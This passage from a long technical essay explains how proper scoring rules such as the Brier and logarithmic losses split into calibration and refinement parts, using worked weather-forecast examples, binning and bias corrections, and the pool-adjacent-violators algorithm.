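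Under the zero-one loss there is no waste, because correcting her 0.8 to 0.6 doesn't change the prediction of rain. A user who believes her keeps the full benefit of 0.10. The three losses penalize her exaggeration by different amounts.

### Murphy's three terms

Meteorologists found the split first, for the Brier loss. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) credits Sanders in 1963 and Murphy in 1973 with the seminal work. The vocabulary took time to settle, and Winkler and Murphy still wrote about the "validity" and "bias" of predictions in their 1968 paper defining proper scoring rules, according to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026).

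Murphy's version has three terms. Suppose a forecaster makes N forecasts using K different probabilities. She states the probability P_k on n_k days, and it rains on o_k of them. If ō is the overall frequency of rain, her average Brier loss is

Σ (n_k/N)(o_k/n_k − P_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k/n_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

Murphy called these terms *reliability*, *resolution* and *uncertainty*. For the 100 days, they are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.25, so the loss is 0.04 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.28.

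The reliability term is the calibration loss. To see that the other two make up the refinement loss, recall that evidence lowers the entropy, on average, by the divergence of the posterior from the prior. If the evidence is the forecast, this means

E[H(r)] = H(π) − E[D(r,π)],

and so

Expected loss = H(π) − E[D(r,π)] + E[D(r,q)].

Uncertainty is the prior entropy, and resolution is the mutual information between the forecast and the weather. Waghmare and Ziegel use the newer names miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, which avoid using "reliability" for a term that is larger when a forecaster is less reliable.

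Murphy's derivation was long and required solving a series of quadratic equations. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a much shorter one, which compares the scores of three sets of forecasts for the same days: the original forecasts, the recalibrated ones, and the base rate every day. In our record their Brier losses are 0.28, 0.24 and 0.25. Reliability is the first minus the second, resolution is the third minus the second, and uncertainty is the third. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty equals the original loss because the other two scores cancel, so the same method works for any loss.

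In the early 1980s, DeGroot and Fienberg derived a similar split for every proper loss when there are two possible outcomes. Few meteorologists seem to have known of their result. Bröcker, who extended it to any finite number of outcomes, admits he learned of it only while preparing his paper. Pohle's *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) extends it to forecasts of averages and quantiles as well as probabilities.

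Pohle applied the split to professional economists' forecasts of US inflation and growth. Their forecasts for the next quarter are far less accurate than those for the current one. Pohle found no sign of miscalibration in either set of forecasts and attributed the whole drop in accuracy to lower resolution. Recalibrating the forecasts would therefore improve them little, because the economists lack information about the next quarter.

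A forecaster's apparent resolution depends on what we use as the prior. Siegert looked at forecasts of average European summer temperatures for 1983 to 2009, made a few months ahead and scored with the CRPS. Temperatures rose over the period, so the long-run distribution is an easy baseline to beat. A simple forecast based on the previous summer's temperature is a better baseline.

| Rival forecast | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Total (°C) |
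|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run distribution | 0.215 | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.138 |
| Based on previous summer | 0.179 | 0.043 | 0.002 | 0.138 |

Nearly half of the apparent resolution disappears with the better rival, although the forecasts and their total loss are the same.

### A test that needs no model

An evaluator can find the total loss by averaging the recorded losses. Splitting it is harder because the refinement loss depends on r, and different observers may have different values of r for the same forecast. But the refinement loss can't exceed the prior entropy, whatever the observer's model. Brümmer uses this to get a lower bound:

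Calibration loss ≥ total loss − H(π).

For the 100 days, the bound is 0.28 − 0.25 = 0.03 under the Brier loss and 0.085 under the logarithmic loss. The actual calibration losses are 0.04 and 0.105. The bound is always too low by exactly the resolution, because it is calculated as if the forecasts carried no information.

If the bound is negative, we learn nothing from it. The forecaster from the last section, who said 0.6 when the frequency of rain was 0.8 and 0.4 when it was 0.2, also has a calibration loss of 0.04. But her total Brier loss is only 0.20, which beats the base rate, so the test doesn't detect that she is too cautious.

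Brümmer calls calibration "useful" if the calibration loss is no larger than the information in the forecasts, and "bad" if it is larger. The test gives a positive number exactly when calibration is bad, so an evaluator who knows the prior can identify bad calibration without estimating any r.

### Swapping the labels

Calibration can be arbitrarily bad even when the information is perfect. In Brümmer's example, a recognizer decides which of two classes a recording belongs to and always gives the correct one a high probability. If this probability is 0.95, the recognizer's logarithmic loss is −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 on every recording. If a programmer then accidentally swaps the two labels, the recognizer gives the correct class a probability of 0.05 every time, and its loss rises to −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0.

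The refinement loss is zero before and after the swap, since someone who knew how to read the output could identify the class every time. The original loss of 0.05 was also entirely calibration loss, because a recognizer that is never wrong should output 1 instead of 0.95. If the classes are equally common, the prior entropy is 0.693, so the model-free test gives a calibration loss of at least 2.3 after the swap.

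A recognizer that outputs 0.95 and is wrong 5 percent of the time is calibrated, so its loss of 0.199 is all refinement loss. Swapping its labels raises the total loss to 2.85, of which 0.199 is still refinement loss and 2.65 is calibration loss.

Swapping the labels raises the loss more when the original recognizer is better. As the probability that the recognizer gives to the correct class approaches 1, its loss approaches zero, while the loss with swapped labels grows without limit.

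### What the forecast leaves out

Some of the refinement loss comes from evidence that no one could have used better, and some comes from evidence that the forecaster had but didn't pass on. Let p_x again be the observer's posterior from the full evidence x, and suppose that the forecast is computed from x. Then r is the average of p_x over all the cases with the same forecast. A forecast is a summary of the evidence, and we know from the data processing inequality how much entropy a summary adds:

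E[H(r)] = E[H(p_x)] + E[D(p_x,r)].

The last term is the *grouping loss*, the loss added by giving the same forecast in cases that the forecaster could have used the evidence to tell apart. For the Brier loss, it is the variance of p_x among cases with the same forecast, averaged over the forecasts. It is 0.01 for the calibrated forecaster who could only tell pairs of evenings apart.

Kull and Flach introduced the grouping loss in 2015. They also split the calibration loss in two by separating out the *adjustment loss*, which arises when the average forecast doesn't match the base rate. The 100-day forecaster has no adjustment loss, because she said 0.8 and 0.2 equally often and it rained on half the days. Her forecasts are still off within each group, but the errors cancel on average.

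Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive the three-way split for any proper loss and point out that each part needs a different remedy. Recalibration can remove only the calibration loss. To reduce the grouping loss, the forecaster has to distinguish more cases. To reduce the remaining loss, she needs new evidence, such as a reading from another instrument. This last part, usually called the "irreducible" loss, is irreducible only for a forecaster limited to x.

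The grouping loss matters most when people use a forecast to make decisions about individuals. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated program that gives a group of patients a 0.6 probability of cancer. Sixty percent of them do have cancer, but the group might consist of two equally large subgroups, one in which everyone has it and one in which 20 percent do. The Brier grouping loss would then be 0.4² = 0.16. Checking the program's calibration wouldn't reveal this loss, and recalibration couldn't fix it.

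The grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody can observe p_x, so Perez-Lebel and his colleagues estimate a lower bound. They take cases with roughly the same score, divide them into regions by their features, and compare how often the event happens in each region. If the score is 0.7 but the frequencies in two equally large regions are 0.6 and 0.8, the Brier grouping loss is at least 0.01. It could be higher, since p_x may also vary within a region. They correct for chance differences in small regions and for the extra variation from grouping scores that are similar but not equal.

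They tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and looked at the probability that each classifier's chosen label was right. On ordinary ImageNet pictures they found little or no grouping loss. On 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object, most of the networks had a substantial grouping loss, and recalibration didn't reduce it. One network, ConvNeXt, was well calibrated overall after recalibration but far too confident about some kinds of picture and not confident enough about others. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on topics it hadn't been trained on, but they found no evidence of any on familiar topics.

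Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked for regions using the networks' last internal layer, from which each network computes its probabilities. The differences they found were therefore present inside the network but missing from the score. Their negative results are weaker evidence than their positive ones, because a lower bound near zero may mean either that there is no grouping loss or that they didn't find the right regions.

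### Calibrated but uninformative

A forecaster can easily be calibrated without being able to tell which days will be wet. If it rains on half the days in a town and she says 0.5 every day, she is perfectly calibrated, but her resolution is zero and her refinement loss is the whole prior entropy. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a case where the evidence supports a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. A forecaster who always says 0.5 there has a Brier loss of 0.25, of which 0.09 is irreducible and 0.16 is grouping loss.

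A simulation by Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules*, compares four forecasters who are all calibrated. The probability of an event depends on the sum of two independent random quantities, the second of which varies more than the first. Each forecaster states the correct probability given what he or she can see. The average losses over 200 cases were:

| What the forecaster sees | Brier | Logarithmic |
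|---|---|---|
| Neither quantity | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| The first | 0.213 | 0.613 |
| The second | 0.167 | 0.499 |
| Both | 0.116 | 0.355 |

A test of calibration alone would give no reason to prefer any of them. Foster and Hart go further in *Calibeating*, arguing that calibration is no evidence of expertise because a forecaster can always make the calibration score as small as she likes. They recommend testing forecasters with the Brier loss, since its refinement part measures how well a forecaster sorts the cases.

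Resin shows how badly things can go when people aim only for calibration. Gupta and Ramdas had reported in 2022 that a version of *histogram binning* gave the lowest calibration error for several image classifiers. This method divides the probabilities for each class into bins and replaces every probability in a bin with the frequency of the class there. In their version, the new probabilities for a picture don't have to add up to 1. Resin took their data and computed the Brier loss as well. These are the averages for seven classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with all losses multiplied by 100:

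| Probabilities | Brier loss | Calibration loss | Resolution | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.327 | 0.039 | 0.702 | 77.5% |
| After histogram binning | 0.865 | 0.003 | 0.128 | 48.3% |
| After smoothed isotonic regression | 0.320 | 0.033 | 0.703 | 77.3% |

Binning removed more than nine tenths of the calibration loss, but the total loss more than doubled and the classifiers mislabeled over half the pictures. The bins merged probabilities that had distinguished one class from another. Rescaling the binned probabilities to add up to 1 lowered the Brier loss only to 0.532. The method in the last row keeps the probabilities for each class in order before rescaling them. It improved calibration slightly without losing any resolution, yet it looks far worse than binning if judged by calibration loss alone.

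A proper loss rewards both calibration and information, which Brümmer calls honesty and diligence. A weather forecaster who states what she believes expects no calibration loss, even if she has studied no data and simply states the base rate. Studying satellite pictures first lowers the refinement loss she expects.

Because the two parts are in the same units, it can be worth giving up some calibration for more information. Suppose two forecasters use different instruments in a town where it rains on half the days. Each says 0.8 before 80 percent of rainy days and 20 percent of dry ones, and 0.2 otherwise, and their mistakes are independent given the weather. Both are calibrated, with a Brier loss of 0.16. A newspaper prints the average of their forecasts. When both say 0.8, the probability of rain is 0.94 because each forecast adds evidence of rain, so the printed 0.8 is too cautious. Charpentier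 and Fernandes Machado note that combining calibrated forecasts generally has this kind of effect. The average has a calibration loss of 0.014, but its refinement loss is only 0.118. Its expected total loss is 0.131, compared with 0.16 for either forecaster alone.

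## The evaluator's empirical posterior

The observer in the last two sections knew how often it rains after each kind of evening, or after each forecast. Someone who tests a forecaster in practice usually has only a list of past forecasts and what happened after each one. Brümmer calls this person the *evaluator* and treats her as another observer, whose probabilities have to come from the list. Suppose the list covers five days:

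| Day | Forecast | Outcome | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Rain | 0.01 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.8 | Rain | 0.04 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 0.7 | Dry | 0.49 | 1.204 |
| 4 | 0.3 | Rain | 0.49 | 1.204 |
| 5 | 0.1 | Dry | 0.01 | 0.105 |

### Turning a list into probabilities

To calculate an expected loss, the evaluator needs to know how likely each forecast is before rain and before a dry day. She could fit a smooth curve to the recorded forecasts, but Brümmer advises against it. There are many ways to fit a curve, and each makes assumptions that may suit some of the competing recognizers and not others. Modelling the evidence itself would be worse, because for raw speech it would be harder than building the recognizer, and the evaluator often gets only the recognizer's outputs.

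For each outcome, he chooses the *empirical distribution*, which divides all the probability equally among the forecasts recorded for that outcome. The forecasts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 each have probability 1/3 for rainy days, and 0.7 and 0.1 each have probability 1/2 for dry days.

With n₁ rainy days, n₀ dry days and a prior π for rain, the expected loss is then

(π/n₁) × (sum of S(q,1) over the rainy days) + ((1 − π)/n₀) × (sum of S(q,0) over the dry days).

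The evaluator averages the losses for each outcome separately and weights the two averages by the prior. The average Brier loss is 0.18 on the rainy days and 0.25 on the dry ones. It rained on three days out of five, and a prior of 0.6 gives 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.208, which is the mean of the five losses. The result is always the mean when the prior is the observed frequency, because the weight on each day's loss, π/n₁ if it rained and (1 − π)/n₀ if it was dry, is then one over the number of days. With this prior and the zero-one loss, the formula gives the ordinary error rate, which is 0.4 here.

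The evaluator can also choose a prior that differs from the class proportions in the test data. Ferrer and Ramos recommend this when the evaluator expects different proportions in actual use. For example, a test of speaker recognition might contain equal numbers of matching and non-matching voices, although matches are rare in actual use.

In Brümmer's formula, the forecaster has to adopt the new prior too. Suppose the five forecasts assumed a prior of 0.6, and the evaluator wants to know how they would do in a town where it rains on 20 percent of days. If the evidence has the same likelihood ratios there, Bayes' rule turns 0.9 into 0.6 and 0.8 into 0.4, and the average Brier loss is 0.124. If she reweighted the old losses without converting the forecasts, she would get 0.236, which would penalize the forecaster for assuming the wrong climate.

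### Certain of every outcome

We can now find the evaluator's posterior for each forecast. A forecast of 0.9 has probability 1/3 before rain and probability 0 before a dry day, so by Bayes' rule the probability of rain after it is

(0.6 × 1/3) / (0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 0) = 1.

The same calculation gives 1 for each of the other forecasts that preceded rain and 0 for each that preceded a dry day. This holds for any prior strictly between 0 and 1, as long as no two forecasts on the list are equal. These values make up the *empirical posterior*, under which the evaluator is certain of every outcome.

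If a certain and correct forecast has a loss of zero, her entropy is therefore zero and, as we saw earlier, the loss of each forecast is its divergence from certainty about what happened. Averaging over the list gives

average loss = 0 + average divergence from the empirical posterior.

On the third day, for example, the Brier loss of 0.49 is the squared distance between the forecast, 0.7, and the evaluator's probability, 0. The average Brier loss of 0.208 and the average logarithmic loss of 0.568 are both entirely divergence. The average logarithmic loss is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the forecasts from the empirical posterior.

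### Why the reading doesn't help with diagnosis

Because this evaluator's posterior has no entropy, the refinement loss is zero and the calibration loss is the whole loss. This is a correct application of the split, because to someone who will only see these five forecasts again, 0.3 does mean rain. The ideal recalibration replaces 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 with 1, and 0.7 and 0.1 with 0. It doesn't define a replacement for 0.5, which isn't one of the five forecasts.

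But every forecaster who never repeats a number gets the same refinement loss of zero. Someone who knows nothing about the weather could add a few random digits to a forecast of 0.5 each time and appear to have as much information as the best meteorologist.

The forecaster in the 100-day record used only two numbers, so her Brier loss of 0.28 split into a refinement loss of 0.24 and a calibration loss of 0.04. Suppose she had added the number of the day in the fifth and later decimal places, saying 0.80001 on one day and 0.80002 on another. She would know no more about the weather, and her loss would still be 0.28 to several decimal places. But each forecast would be unique to its day, so the refinement loss would fall to 0 and the calibration loss would rise to 0.28.

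Ferrer and Ramos call the result a "meaningless decomposition", because the same posterior would not have zero entropy on any other set of data. Brümmer admits that trying to make the split work on real data led him into "an extended wild-goose chase". It inspired the title of his dissertation, and he also names it as the biggest obstacle to finishing the dissertation.

### Grouping forecasts into bins

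The usual solution is to treat similar forecasts as identical. The evaluator divides the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals, or *bins*, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the frequency of rain there. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* lists this among the limitations of Murphy's split, which often requires altering the raw forecasts first.

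The answer depends on the bins. These are the Brier terms for the five days, using bins of equal width:

| Number of bins | Refinement loss | Calibration loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.002 | 0.242 |
| 2 | 0.233 | 0.047 | 0.280 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.127 | 0.227 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.208 | 0.208 |

With a single bin, the evaluator ignores the differences between forecasts, and the refinement loss is the prior entropy. With ten bins, each forecast has its own bin, which gives the empirical posterior again. Brümmer concludes that the refinement loss is undefined until someone chooses the bins, and he knows of no principle for choosing them.

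The sums also differ from the true average loss of 0.208 whenever a bin contains different forecasts, because the calculation replaces them with their average. The discrepancy is usually smaller than in this tiny example. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) analysed ten years of daily forecasts of whether the temperature in Dresden would be more than 5 °C above its seasonal norm. With ten bins, the terms added up to 0.0875, while the average Brier loss was 0.0868.

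Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are all close to 0.5, and it always rains when the last digit of her forecast is even and never when it is odd. Any bin of reasonable width contains both kinds of forecast, so the frequency of rain in it is about 0.5 and she looks perfectly calibrated. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that for any choice of bins there is an example like this, where the binned error is zero but the typical gap between the forecast and the correct probability is at least 0.49. They also prove that, sampling error aside, binning can lower the measured calibration error but not raise it.

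They then recalibrated an image classifier and tested it on 25,000 ImageNet pictures. The typical gap seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, a common choice, and was at least twice as large with more bins. The finer bins may have revealed real miscalibration, but narrow bins also make even a perfect forecaster look miscalibrated.

### How chance looks like miscalibration

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 0.8 chance of rain on each of n days. The frequency of rain on those days, f, varies by chance around 0.8 with variance 0.8 × 0.2/n = 0.16/n. The evaluator measures a Brier calibration loss of (f − 0.8)², whose expected value is this variance. The measured refinement loss, f(1 − f), is too low by the same amount on average.

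| Days in the bin | Expected calibration loss | Expected refinement loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.144 |
| 50 | 0.0032 | 0.1568 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.16 |

With one day in the bin, f is either 0 or 1, and the whole expected loss of 0.16 counts as calibration loss. The empirical posterior therefore has the most extreme form of an error that affects every binned estimate. Even with 50 days per bin, the evaluator should expect to measure a calibration loss of 0.0032 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

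*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports the same effect for the most common calibration measure in machine learning, which averages the absolute gap between forecast and frequency instead of the squared gap. The study simulated a classifier built to be perfectly calibrated, with probabilities resembling those of a real image classifier. With 15 bins, the measured error was consistently large.

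So the evaluator has to balance two errors. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) gives a formula for the second. Once the bins are narrow enough to reveal the miscalibration, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the number of cases divided by the square root of the number of bins, so using four times as many bins halves the ratio.

### Correcting for chance

Since we know how large the error from chance is on average, we can subtract an estimate of it. In *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, Ferro and Fricker (2012) proposed subtracting f(1 − f)/(n − 1) from the measured calibration loss for each bin with n cases and frequency f. For the calibrated forecaster who says 0.8, this correction averages exactly 0.16/n when n is at least 2, so it removes the whole error on average.

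In the 100-day record, each bin has 50 days and frequencies of 0.6 or 0.4, so the correction is 0.24/49 = 0.0049.

| Brier term | As measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | 0.0400 | 0.0351 |
| Refinement loss | 0.2400 | 0.2449 |
| Total | 0.2800 | 0.2800 |

The correction moves some of the loss from calibration to refinement and leaves the total unchanged. In Murphy's three-term decomposition, it also lowers the resolution from 0.0100 to 0.0076. It raises the uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.2525, because the variation in a finite record understates the long-run variation.

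The correction matters most for good forecasters. In Siegert's Dresden data, it lowered the measured calibration loss from 0.00091 to 0.00041, so more than half of the apparent miscalibration was probably noise. The corrected figure had a standard error of about 0.00045, so the rest could easily be chance too.

Siegert also simulated a forecaster whose true calibration loss was 0.034. He drew 100 records of 250 forecasts each, using only six different probabilities. The measured calibration loss was too high by 0.0032 on average, and the corrected one was too low by 0.0012. But each figure typically varied by about 0.012 from one record to the next. The correction reduces a bias that was small compared with this variation, and it can't reduce the variation.

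The correction also fails in some cases. If it rains on exactly eight of ten days with a forecast of 0.8, the measured calibration loss is 0 and the corrected one is −0.018, although a calibration loss can't be negative. If a bin has only one case, the formula becomes 0/0, and Siegert leaves such bins uncorrected. No other formula would work for these bins, because the expected value of anything computed from one yes/no outcome is linear in the probability of rain, whereas the Brier calibration loss is quadratic. Ferro and Fricker show that no version of the split is free of bias, and they recommend theirs only because its biases are smaller. The correction doesn't help with miscalibration that cancels out inside a wide bin either.

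The correction works best for forecasters that give the same probabilities repeatedly. Kumar and his colleagues studied models that output only B different probabilities, each of them reasonably often. To estimate the squared calibration error to within half of its value, the uncorrected method needs roughly in proportion to B cases, while the corrected method needs roughly in proportion to the square root of B. In their test on CIFAR-10 images, the corrected estimates were closer to the value for the full set of 7,000 images, especially when there were few cases or many bins.

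### Is refinement a property of the forecasts?

People who correct for bias assume that the quantity they are estimating has a true value. Siegert defines the calibration and refinement terms by the probability of the event given the forecast, and treats the values computed from a record as estimates of those terms. Bröcker (2012), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, also treats the terms as quantities to estimate, as does Pohle, who replaces what he calls "naive" binning with a smooth curve. On this view, the cases are draws from a fixed distribution. The forecaster has one true refinement loss, even if nobody knows it, and more data should bring the estimate closer to it.

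Brümmer denies that there is such a number. He argues that the information in a forecast depends on the observer's prior knowledge and her model, so it is "not an intrinsic property of the recognizer output". His example is a proof that P = NP. The proof would carry a great deal of information for most computer scientists, who thought P = NP very unlikely when he wrote, but only about one bit for somebody who had never heard of the problem and thought it as likely to be true as false. He also thinks that an evaluator's first job is to document how well a recognizer did on the given data, without predicting how it will do on other data. The average loss is enough for that, so the evaluator needs no refinement loss.

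The P = NP example proves less than he needs, because it concerns a single statement, whereas forecasts can repeat. Suppose a forecaster says 0.8 on 10,000 days and it rains on 6,000 of them. Observers who regard the days as alike will now nearly all put the probability of rain at about 0.6 when she says 0.8, even if they began with very different ideas of what her 0.8 meant. Their Brier refinement losses for those days will therefore all be close to 0.24. Even if the refinement loss isn't an intrinsic property of her forecasts, that makes little practical difference here.

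When forecasts don't repeat, observers have to make a further assumption, such as that 0.801 and 0.802 mean nearly the same thing. Kumar and colleagues show that without such an assumption nobody can estimate the calibration error of a model with a continuous range of outputs, and add that nobody can check the assumption in practice. The forecaster with the meaningful last digit is an example. Here Brümmer is right that the record alone doesn't determine the refinement loss, even if a fixed distribution exists.

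The assumption of a fixed distribution can also fail. Suppose that when the forecast is 0.8, the event has probability 0.7 in winter and 0.5 in summer. A list with equal numbers of winter and summer days gives a frequency of 0.6 and a refinement loss of 0.24, while a list with three winter days for every summer day gives 0.65 and 0.2275. The refinement loss depends on the proportion of winter and summer days in the list, and collecting more days in the same proportions won't reveal this.

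Brümmer's view that evaluation should only document the past is harder to accept. People who test a speech recognizer usually want to know how it will handle the next recording, and Ferrer and Ramos say that anyone who reports an error rate on test data is in effect making a prediction. They agree with Brümmer that no true distribution is available, but conclude that the evaluator should choose a reference distribution that predicts unseen data well, which the empirical posterior does not do.

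Under their alternative, the two terms add up to the loss expected under the chosen reference, which may differ from the average loss on the record. If the evaluator of the 100 days expects mostly winter weather, she might take a forecast of 0.8 to mean 0.65 and a forecast of 0.2 to mean 0.35. Her refinement loss is then 0.2275 and her calibration loss is 0.0225, for a total of 0.25, while the forecaster's recorded loss was 0.28. Ferrer and Ramos warn that with a poor reference, even the total can be a bad guide to performance.

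Brümmer allows that the average loss is a reasonable estimate for new data if they resemble the old. This suggests a better argument for relying on the total that doesn't require giving up prediction. If the cases come from a fixed distribution, the expected value of the average recorded loss equals the expected loss on a new case, however many cases are recorded, because S(q,y) depends only on the forecast and the outcome. To find the refinement loss, an evaluator must first estimate the probability of rain given each forecast, and her errors bias the result.

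Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, measured how large these errors are with current methods. This required knowing the correct answer, which real data never provide. So they fitted a model to the forecasts and outcomes of 176 real yes/no classifiers and used it as what Brümmer calls the observer, treating its probabilities as the truth and drawing new outcomes from them.

Most methods that learned the meaning of the forecasts from the same cases they were evaluating overestimated the average absolute gap, in 69 to 98 percent of trials. Methods that learned it from separate cases tend to underestimate the gap, and they overestimated it in only 13 to 34 percent of trials. For the Brier calibration loss, the method that Berta and colleagues recommend was the most accurate of those they compared, but its median estimate was only 37 percent of the true value. Many of the classifiers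 were almost perfectly calibrated, which makes estimation hardest, but the test sets had between about 900 and 10,000 cases, as many as most evaluators can hope for.

An evaluator can therefore defend a refinement loss when the forecaster used a few probabilities many times under stable conditions. When forecasts rarely repeat, the refinement loss depends heavily on how she groups or smooths them, so she should report her method with it. Brümmer drops the refinement loss and keeps a calibration loss, which he redefines by limiting the corrections an evaluator may apply to the forecasts. He rules out the correction that turns each of the five forecasts into its recorded outcome, because no forecaster could have made that correction before knowing the outcomes.

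## Measuring calibration by the best permitted recalibration

Brümmer's new definition compares a forecaster with the best corrected version of her own forecasts. The evaluator decides which functions to allow as corrections, applies them to the recorded forecasts, and finds the lowest average loss that any of them reaches. Then

calibration loss = average loss as stated − lowest average loss after a permitted recalibration.

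Both terms are averages over the recorded outcomes, so the evaluator no longer needs a probability of rain for each forecast. But she has to choose which recalibrations to permit. Brümmer's standard is the best recognizer that its developers could reasonably have submitted.

### Which corrections to permit

Brümmer requires the set to contain two functions. One is the identity, which leaves every forecast unchanged. Including it means the lowest loss can't be higher than the stated loss, so the calibration loss is never negative. It is zero if no permitted correction helps.

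The other function replaces every forecast with the prior π. Its average loss is the prior entropy H(π), so the calibration loss is still at least the total loss minus H(π), whatever else the set contains.

The rest of the set can change the answer a great deal. These are the Brier results for the 100-day record:

| Permitted corrections | Best correction | Loss afterwards | Calibration loss |
|---|---|---|---|
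| Identity and constants | Say 0.5 every day | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Increasing functions | Change 0.8 to 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Any relabelling of single days | Say 1 on rainy days and 0 on dry ones | 0 | 0.28 |

The correction in the last row is a function of her forecasts only if no two days have the same forecast, as was the case when she added the day's number.

If the only permitted corrections are the identity and constants, the best correction discards what the forecaster knows about the weather. If any relabelling is permitted, the whole loss becomes calibration loss again. For two outcomes, Brümmer permits the increasing functions, including those with flat stretches, so raising the forecast never lowers the corrected chance of rain. He also wants two permitted corrections in a row to count as a permitted correction, so that a forecaster who has already adjusted her scale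 faces the same test as one who hasn't.

Permitting only increasing corrections limits what counts as information. The earlier recognizer with the swapped labels had a logarithmic loss of 3.0. If the classes are equally common, the best increasing correction is to say 0.5 every time, which leaves a loss of 0.693 and gives a calibration loss of 2.3. Under Brümmer's rule, the recognizer therefore looks uninformative as well as badly calibrated. If the evaluator also permitted decreasing functions, she could swap the labels back and remove the whole 3.0.

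### The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm

To find the best increasing function, the evaluator can use the *pool-adjacent-violators* (PAV) algorithm, which Ayer and colleagues published in 1955. Here is how it works on the five days from the previous section:

1. Sort the days by forecast: 0.1 (dry), 0.3 (rain), 0.7 (dry), 0.8 (rain), 0.9 (rain).
2. Put each day in a group of its own and give it its outcome as a new probability: 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.
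3. Look for neighbouring groups in which the lower forecast has the higher new probability. Here 0.3 has become 1 and 0.7 has become 0.
4. Merge those groups and give all their days the frequency of rain in the merged group. The forecasts 0.3 and 0.7 both become 0.5.
5. Repeat until the new probabilities never fall. Here they are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, so the algorithm stops.

The average Brier loss falls from 0.208 to 0.1, so the calibration loss is 0.108. The logarithmic loss falls from 0.568 to 0.277, for a calibration loss of 0.291.

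One merger can lead to another. If it had also rained on the day with a forecast of 0.1, the starting values would be 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Merging the second and third days gives 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The first value is now higher than the second, so the algorithm merges the first three days and gives each the value 2/3.

Brümmer notes the irony that this is close to the binning he had rejected, because the corrected values are frequencies of rain within groups of similar forecasts. But the data determine the number of groups and their boundaries, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose them. His program also takes only a few seconds to process a few million scores.

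### One answer for every proper loss

Brümmer proves that the algorithm's solution is optimal for every regular binary proper loss at once, including those that aren't strictly proper, such as the zero-one loss. Ayer and colleagues had proved this for the logarithmic loss, and later authors for losses whose expected value is convex in the forecast. Some proper losses don't have that property, so Brümmer needed a different proof.

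His proof relies on a weaker property that all these losses share. Suppose it rained on a fraction r of the days in a group, and we have to give them all the same forecast q. The average loss is H(r,q), which is lowest at q = r because the loss is proper. It also never falls as q moves further from r in either direction. For a smooth entropy curve, we can see this by differentiating the tangent formula H(r,q) = H(q) + H′(q)(r − q) with respect to q, which gives

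H″(q)(r − q).

Since H is concave, H″(q) is never positive. The slope is therefore zero or negative when q is below r, and zero or positive when q is above r.

Now suppose the lower of two neighbouring groups of forecasts has the higher frequency of rain, say 0.7 against 0.4. An increasing function can't give the first group a higher value than the second. If it gives them 0.5 and 0.6, we can raise the first value towards 0.7 and lower the second towards 0.4 until they meet, without increasing the loss. The best common value is then the frequency of rain in the combined group. This is the merging step, and it doesn't depend on the formula for a particular loss. Brümmer also shows that the optimal function can be constant within a merged group.

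The solution depends only on the order of the forecasts and on the outcomes, so it also works for scores not meant to be probabilities. If the evaluator changes the prior, the corrected probabilities change by Bayes' rule, but the underlying likelihood ratios stay the same.

Smaller sets of corrections don't have these properties. For example, if the evaluator permits only corrections that multiply the log-odds by a positive number and add a constant, the best multiplier and constant usually depend on the loss and the prior. Brümmer accepts this dependence when there are more than two classes and uses a restricted set of that kind.

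### Reliability diagrams with no bins to choose

A *reliability diagram* plots how often an event happened against the forecast probability. The points for a calibrated forecaster lie close to the diagonal. The usual version depends on the choice of bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) recommend a version that three of them introduced in 2021, which plots the PAV-corrected value of each forecast against the forecast itself. The flat stretches of the curve are the bins the algorithm formed. They also draw a band where 90 percent of such curves would lie if the forecasts were calibrated, so the reader can judge whether a departure from the diagonal might be due to chance.

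Using these corrected forecasts in Siegert's comparison of three scores gives miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty terms for any proper loss. For the five days, the Brier score is miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, or 0.108 − 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.208. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that the terms always add up exactly and are never negative, neither of which is guaranteed with ordinary bins. If a forecaster uses a few probabilities repeatedly, and the event's observed frequency never falls as the forecast probability rises, the Brier terms are the same as Murphy's.

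This method was applied to day-ahead forecasts of solar flares for 2016 and 2017. Flares of the chosen size occurred on about 30 percent of days, and the Brier uncertainty was 0.211.

| Source of forecast | Brier loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| US weather agency (NOAA) | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
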